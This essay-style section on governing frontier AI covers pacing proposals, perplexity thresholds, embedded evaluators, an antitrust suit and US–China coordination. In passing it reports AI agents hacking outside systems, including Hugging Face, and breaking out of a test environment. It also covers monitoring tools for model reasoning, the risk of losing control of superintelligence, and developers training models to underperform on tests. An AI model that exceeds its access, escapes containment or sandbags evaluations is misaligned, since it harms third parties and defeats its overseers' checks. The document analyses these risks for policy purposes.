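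Fines may not deter a company that expects to win the whole contest. If a secret lead were worth 1,000 and the odds of detection were even, the fine would have to be 2,000 to offset the gain, and a company that had won such a lead might be able to ignore the fine. Inspectors would have to discover the cheating before the company gained the lead. In a stag hunt, by contrast, inspections could provide enough reassurance without any penalty.

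### The proposals of autumn 2026

| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it covers | Who checks | Cost of breaking it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps, September | The rate of "unchecked" progress, with no figure | Anthropic at first, then other companies in democracies, then other countries | Embedded evaluators | None named | Governments in part |
| White House accord, September | No limit, but four layers of control | Six companies | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company | None | Each company's board |
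| OpenAI's thresholds, November | Capability, measured partly by perplexity | Developers that agree to it | Nobody named | None named | Nobody named |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Unsafe models, and the use of new models in AI research | All frontier developers, by law | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | A blocked model | A government agency |

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out the September plan in three steps. First, every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, coordination would extend to authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies.

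The plan sensibly sets up the checking before the limit, because a company has little reason to accept a limit if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to theirs. The plan's weak point is the second step, the limit itself, because Amodei gave no figure for it and no penalty for exceeding it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk's whole endorsement was "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

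On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. A company first monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are breaking into other systems. A second internal team checks that this monitoring works, and then an independent outsider does the same. Finally, a board committee receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

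The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company could meet all four requirements while developing models as fast as it liked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, so one company's good report may mean less than another's. The auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals gain no assurance unless the company publishes the results.

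The second layer already looks fragile, because an internal team can find a problem and still fail to get anyone to act on it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The membership is also odd, since the six signatories include Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips to the others, but not Microsoft, which trains large models of its own.

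The accord may matter more for what it leads to. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text also allows for turning the four layers into law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*). Altman later suggested that the companies could use their commitment to common standards to discuss OpenAI's proposed yardstick.

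OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes common limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. OpenAI wants these limits because it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards, and because its September pause had been costly. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough to pass each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would concentrate on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, since more capable models have become harder to monitor.

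This ceiling would move, so it would favour the leader less than a speed limit would. But according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the proposal did not specify what the safety milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. A threshold that nobody verifies would not provide the assurance that OpenAI says is missing.

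Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, comes closest to a complete design, because it would replace a voluntary agreement with a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
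- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block an unacceptable model.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
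- An agency would set capability thresholds and stop the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety.

An advantage of the waiting period is that it would slow companies most when AI was advancing fastest. If AI became able to build its successor in 30 days, a 60-day wait would triple the cycle to 90 days. If each generation took 180 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by at most a third. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

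The rule depends on what counts as a much more capable model. A company could make ten improvements of 5 per cent each, all too small to trigger the waiting period, and end up with a model 63 per cent better on whatever scale the law used. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through the waiting period.

The thresholds are less developed. Amodei gives no values but suggests that a body such as CAISSI, a federal centre for AI standards, should set them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that the risk assessments and tests would have any force. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. Other companies could also write a document that satisfied the law and follow different rules in practice,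 which regulators could detect only by looking inside the companies.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then uses other methods to turn it into a product. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token in text held out of its training, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

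OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. The last column of the table converts this into the probability the model typically gave to the actual next token, assuming the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
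| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small gains in prediction came with very large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which figure. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution based on the past trend. He wants developers to commit to a first limit and not pass it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

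Developers' figures are hard to compare because they test their models on different text. Pachocki's come from OpenAI's internal code, which rivals can't normally use. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because OpenAI let it use the same test and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mowshowitz quotes the result of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft placed this in the same range as the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

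The way a developer divides text into tokens affects the error it reports. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total error of 200 on the logarithmic scale. One developer divides the passage into 250 tokens and reports 200 ÷ 250, or 0.80. The other divides it into 200 tokens and reports 1.00, which makes its model look much worse. Suleyman suggests dividing the total error by the size of the text instead, a measure called bits per byte, which would give both models the same score.

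Differences in training would still affect scores. A developer that trained its model on more code would do better on a test made of code, even if its model were no more capable at anything else. A ceiling would also give companies a reason to score badly, though they normally want to score well. They might choose training data that left a model weak on the test and strong elsewhere. A test that an outsider kept secret and changed regularly would make this harder.

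The most serious gap is that training a model to reason step by step, which happens after the prediction stage, makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and could do much more. A company could therefore stop at the agreed perplexity and keep making its models more dangerous. Pachocki recognises this and wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements. He also warns that progress will appear to slow as models approach the limit of how well text can be predicted, which is unknown, even though each small gain may then bring a larger jump in ability.

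Perplexity could still be useful as an early warning, because it shows when a developer's underlying models are improving quickly, even if that developer's figures can't be compared with anyone else's. Ajeya Cotra of METR hopes that other companies will publish theirs, but Anthropic had not done so by early December. Mowshowitz's explanation is mundane: Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and securities law restricted what it could disclose until 14 December. But he also criticises the company for preferring tests of capability without naming one.

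### What embedded evaluators can see

An outside tester who receives a finished model can't tell how the company trained it or what staff did with it before release. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to cover those stages by verifying that the company was keeping its safety commitments, reporting incidents and assessing its training methods. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

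With that kind of access, an evaluator could check compliance with a waiting period by looking at records of which models the researchers had used. The evaluator could also run a shared perplexity test and see whether the company had trained a model to do badly on it. Better detection would also allow a smaller penalty.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. But those supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank. An organisation such as METR has no such power over an AI company, and under a voluntary arrangement the company could end its access. Amodei's November principles would prevent this by making access compulsory.

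The companies have begun this work but have not yet done all they promised. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic was now working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. Mowshowitz welcomes this but reports that the companies are not giving evaluators full employee-like access. He says they have trade secrets to protect and that full access is expensive and inconvenient. An evaluator with partial access could miss a project that the company would prefer to keep secret.

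Evaluators also need permission to share what they find. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin strongly suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains figures equivalent to OpenAI's perplexity scores. If he is right, METR knows how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but Anthropic's rivals and the public do not. An agreement could let evaluators report only whether a company had kept to the limit. Rivals would get the assurance they needed without learning how close the race was, knowledge that might tempt them to cut corners.

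### When a safety pact breaks competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Rival companies may each decide independently to delay a model, but they risk breaking the law if they agree to do so together. Publishing an accident report carries little legal risk because every company remains free to compete. A common safety test carries more risk, particularly if it keeps newcomers out. Agreeing not to release a better model before a certain date is the riskiest of the three because it directly limits what customers can buy.

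Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe work. The court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would have a better argument for a common test than for a joint delay, because a test can help customers choose a safe product.

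On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company behind the chatbot Grok. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, is a proposed class action on behalf of other subscribers. The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

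The plaintiffs rely on what executives said in public, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptances. They treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

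Lehane's remark is the most awkward of these for the companies, because it confirms private discussions. But working together on safety is not necessarily an agreement to slow down, and the companies' later behaviour does not suggest that they made one. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that leading companies had continued to release advanced models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The companies could cite this as evidence that they had no pact, but it would also suggest that their calls for restraint had little effect.

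The court has not decided whether the companies broke the law. No class had been certified by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). SpaceXAI then tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to let it separate, which was a procedural decision (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

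The lawsuit makes conditional commitments harder to use. A public promise to hold back if named rivals do the same resembles an offer, and a rival that publicly agrees seems to accept it. Companies can lower their legal risk by discussing only accidents and test methods, not release dates, prices or training schedules. An independent body could write the standard and open it to newcomers, and each company could decide separately whether to follow it. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. A favourable answer would not prevent customers from suing, but an exemption passed by Congress could.

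A law is the safest route, because the companies would be obeying the state instead of an agreement among themselves. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But a law is also the slowest route. Amodei gave that as his reason for wanting companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, but talks about such standards exposed them to the lawsuit.

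### The case against coordination

The oldest objection is that slower AI means later cures and slower growth. Andreessen argues that people would die as a result. A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to make up for those deaths. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of all deaths worldwide, and an agreement delayed it by a year. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved would equal the number lost if the delay reduced the chance of extinction by 0.125 percentage points.

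If the risk is 0.12 per cent, the sceptics' median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. If the risk is 20 per cent, the concerned group's median, removing less than a hundredth of it would justify the delay. The calculation leaves out smaller disasters and future generations, both of which favour caution. It also assumes that a year's delay at the frontier postpones the benefits by a full year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people take decades to make use of a new technology, the benefits could be postponed by much less.

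Amodei accepts that slowing AI development would delay its benefits. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. But he argues that today's models are capable enough to learn from, so an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety research. An agreement that restricted capability research without requiring any safety research would not meet that condition.

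Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they argue that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. This argument is stronger against a cap on AI capability than against auditing, which would still be useful if superintelligence never arrived.

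Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, alleges regulatory capture. He thinks rules that only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this concern. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small companies would be exempt and could even gain an advantage, but a challenger would have to start complying just as it became large enough to threaten the leaders.

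Amodei's other requests also count against the charge. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with federal rules to protect a company from being sued for negligence. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points. But Anthropic would still benefit from a rule that matched its existing practices, and the threshold could favour whichever company helped to set it. That danger would be smaller if the companies set neither the test nor the threshold.

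Le Pogam also worries about the regulator, complaining that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. The concern is reasonable, because the Trump administration had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models that summer, and Trump's allies treat Amodei as an opponent. An agency that could block any model could use that power against a company the president disliked. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants authorities to follow clear procedures when they block a model. Published thresholds and a right to appeal to the courts would make that safeguard more convincing.

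David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, sees little need for binding rules. He responded to the White House accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that trust and innovation were not in conflict and that "safety is how trust is earned." On this view, a careless company loses customers, so it has its own reasons to be careful. Huang has an interest in this argument because a slowdown might leave Nvidia's chips unsold, but the argument could still be correct.

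Market pressure works best when the customer is harmed. A business whose AI agent deletes its database will probably look for another supplier. But when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had not asked them to do anything, and that pressure is much weaker in such cases. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

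The subscribers' lawyers also object to self-policing, but they direct their objection at the companies that want to slow down. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they describe Amodei's plan as a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability." Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told CBS News, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. Rowley and Amodei therefore agree that the danger is serious and that companies should not be left to manage it alone. Amodei would let the companies start talking before Congress acts, but Rowley's clients want a court to stop them.

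## Extending an agreement to rival states

A rule that slowed every American developer would leave Chinese developers free to carry on. Opponents of restraint argue that China would gain whatever the United States gave up. They make three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that China is close enough to overtake the United States, that it would press on while American companies slowed down, and that the country in front would win an advantage its rival could not undo.

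### How far ahead the United States is

After his summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him but gives no measurement to support the figure. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), however, describes Chinese models as often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

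The gap in chips is probably wider than the gap in models. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his government's export restrictions, but older evidence points the same way. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*, from September 2025, explained that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei relied on stockpiles of foreign high-speed memory. Analysts expected Huawei's likely Chinese supplier to make enough memory in 2026 for at most 300,000 of its AI chips, while Huawei was advertising a single cluster with more than 520,000 newer ones. These forecasts do not show how many chips China has made since.

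The lead determines how long the United States could slow down alone without falling behind. Suppose the lead is the time China would need to reach today's American level, and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If China carried on at full speed, this much of the lead would remain:

| American slowdown | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months | Lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for 3 months | 3 | 9 | 15 |
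| Half speed for a year | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Stop for a year | China 6 months ahead | 0 | 6 |

If Trump's estimate is right, American developers could stop for three months and still be at least nine months ahead. His figure is therefore a better argument against a long pause than against a short one.

The table may overstate the loss, because some Chinese progress may depend on American models. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, slower American releases would slow China too. But the table would understate the loss if AI began to speed up its own development, because a few months could then matter much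 more than they do now.

### What the two governments have said

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei called for both cooperation with China and measures against it. He urged the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machinery out of China, stop smugglers and prevent Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

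China's official reply came from Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, who said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. A senior security official accused "certain nations" in an essay of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. The harshest language came from the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid whose editorials are not government policy. It called Anthropic's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. None of these responses rejected talks, and Guo said that all parties should work together on AI.

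Trump was just as hostile to the essay's main proposal. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi did not repeat that, and at the White House he spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

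Both countries' language about the dangers of AI became stronger in November. An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Qiushi is much closer to the Chinese leadership than the Global Times is, but its essays do not commit the government to any measure. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" because superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

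This was a real change for Trump, who had previously been reluctant to add any guardrails. But he has not offered to slow American development if China does the same. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Whether China would slow down too

The United States has not slowed its AI development, so there is only indirect evidence of how China would respond if it did. That evidence suggests that China wants to avoid falling behind, but not that it is racing to build superintelligence.

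Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". Some Chinese scholars describe its aims in similar terms. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, writes that the United States seeks a machine that transcends human abilities, while China prefers specialised systems that bring practical returns. According to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, thinks China should aim for rough parity instead of trying to crush its opponent. Both essays date from 2025, and neither scholar speaks for the government. Chinese companies may also be more ambitious than the state.

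Some evidence points the other way. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, concluded in May that Xi appeared to be trying to gain time and strategic space and to prevent new export controls. A government with those aims would have good reason to use an American slowdown to catch up. China could also benefit without reaching the frontier. Di wants China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, and the competition to supply other countries would continue even if China and the United States stopped building more powerful models.

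If China wants parity, it would probably reject a speed limit, which protects the country in the lead, and prefer a ceiling, which the United States would find harder to accept.

The United States could learn more by making a small conditional offer. For instance, it could offer to make its developers wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, provided China did the same and both sides admitted inspectors. American developers would have to slow down only if China accepted, and inspectors would then soon find out whether it was complying. A refusal would be ambiguous, however, since China might object to the inspectors rather than the wait.

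### Three strategies and what each assumes

One strategy is to build artificial general intelligence before rival states do. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build it. The strategy assumes that the United States would finish first, could control what it built, and would keep its advantage.

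Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence about whether it would give a country a lasting advantage is indirect. Rendall and colleagues describe the arguments on both sides. Supporters of the idea think a country whose AI rapidly improved itself might neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons by learning to find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough. New ideas also have to pass through procurement and production before they change the balance of power.

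Experience so far suggests that a lead in models is hard to keep, since rivals can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. They cannot copy a chip factory that way, so a lead in chips should last longer. A lasting lead in chips is a reason to think that the United States can slow down modestly without falling behind.

A second strategy is mutual deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state seemed about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centres. Because each state knows this, none tries to dominate.

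A state can stop a rival's AI project by attacking it only if it notices the project in time, is able to disable it and is willing to take the risk. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the last two conditions would be met. Cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres to stop work that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that a state might take the risk if it could see that the other side's AI was improving itself very fast, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

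Deterrence therefore depends on each side being able to observe the other's programme. Much of that information would also help to verify an agreement. But a state that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres, which would make both deterrence and verification harder. Deterrence between states also does not remove the danger of people losing control of a superintelligence. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of one a thousand times more capable than they are.

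The third position is that racing defeats its own purpose. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from the belief that motivates the race, which is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival that understands it has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Hurrying also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own system. If the leader keeps control, whoever commands the system would have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

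The argument is strongest against someone who already believes that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. Someone who expects gradual gains can reject that premise, but then has less reason to race. The claim that racing risks an attack is weaker, for the same reasons that deterrence is doubtful. A rival that dismisses superintelligence will not start a war over it. The claim about losing control has become stronger since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, although that incident does not show how a far more capable system would behave. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI threatens human existence or that it does not.

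Katzke and Futerman's argument also does not show that stopping alone is safe. If the United States stopped and China carried on, the United States would avoid losing control of its own superintelligence but would still face China's. Their argument therefore mainly supports joint restraint.

### The incident channel

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the key passages from both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both provide for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" by or in November. But the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology superintelligence, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

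Neither passage defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the channel. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face hack would clearly fit Triolo's example if the systems were in either country, but it might not count as the serious harm Chan describes.

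The first of Triolo's conditions is a problem for the United States, where Congress had passed no law on the most advanced models by early December. The US government cannot warn China about an accident that a company has not disclosed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen summit that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

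An alert could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American agent escaped and damaged a Chinese power station, Beijing might mistake the damage for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning would give Beijing a reason to wait, but only if it believed the warning, and a government that had launched an attack could also call it an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it came with technical records that the other side could check, but those records might reveal how the model works. Triolo thinks the warning channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

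American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the talks did not continue under the next American president. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the United States treated them as a specialised way to manage security risks. If China still sees talks that way, it might suspend them during an unrelated dispute, when the two governments most need them.

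### From narrow bans to a joint pause

In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with rival governments from most to least feasible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Each agreement requires the parties to check more than the one before.

| Agreement | What each country would have to verify |
|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | That the other's public models refuse to help, and that its government is not using AI this way in secret |
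| Test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | That developers run the agreed tests properly and release the same model they tested |
| Limit the speed at which AI improves AI | How much automated research developers do, including with models they have not released |
| Slow all AI development substantially, or pause it | That nobody is secretly training a more powerful model in any large data centre |

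The ban is the most feasible option mainly because both governments already want it, rather than because it is easy to verify. Bessent said talks could cover keeping biological and cyber weapons away from non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Each country can test the other's public models for these risks but cannot easily detect secret military use.

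Tests before release would need earlier access. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a useful start, but it would not oblige either country to run a test or act on the result.

Amodei argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit, because progress would only slow from extremely fast to somewhat fast. He compares it with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. Rendall and colleagues point out that such comparisons are limited because inspectors can count planes and missiles, but AI is hard to count and its capabilities are hard to measure. Inspectors could count chips, but developers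 can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and to do AI research the next.

Faster progress would also leave inspectors less time. Suppose both countries agree to move at half of today's speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. If the other takes four months to notice, the cheater gains two months of progress at today's speed. But if automated research lets the cheater move at five times today's speed, it gains (5 − 0.5) × 4, or 18 months, which is about the lead Trump claims. A speed limit would therefore be much easier to enforce if inspections were in place before AI automated most AI research.

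The agreements reached so far are narrower than any of these. In Lima in 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions more generally. But he described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as any "major military operation", and VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved each recommendation within seconds would arguably satisfy Bessent's wording.

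Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the international cooperation needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The American and Chinese governments also disagree about who should take part. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, which Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" seems to rule out. A deal between the two countries alone would be simpler, but other governments might object to rules they did not help write. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already made a similar complaint about American companies setting the limits among themselves.

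### How export controls help and hurt

Export controls can make it safer for the United States to slow AI development. If they keep the American lead at 18 months instead of letting it shrink to six, American developers can work at half speed for a year and still be ahead. The controls also limit how quickly China could exploit a slowdown.

To Beijing, a country that restricts its rival's access to chips and then proposes that everyone slow down appears to be protecting its lead. That was essentially the complaint in the Global Times, and Amodei made it easy to raise by calling for both chip restrictions and a slowdown in the same essay.

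The timing of new controls can make this worse. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could also restrict its supply of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs. The two leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, so the damage to trust has limits.

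The controls may also weaken themselves over time. Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump also said that if American companies did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", but he wants to sell only older chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, while it built up its own industry.

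Chinese self-sufficiency in chips would make an agreement harder to verify. Sales of American chips leave records of how many went where, and a cloud company knows who rents its machines. Washington would have no such records for chips that China made and used at home. The United States could make its export controls more useful in negotiations by stating what would end them. For example, it could offer to license better chips for data centres that admitted inspectors. This would give China a reason to allow inspections, though the United States would give up part of its lead.

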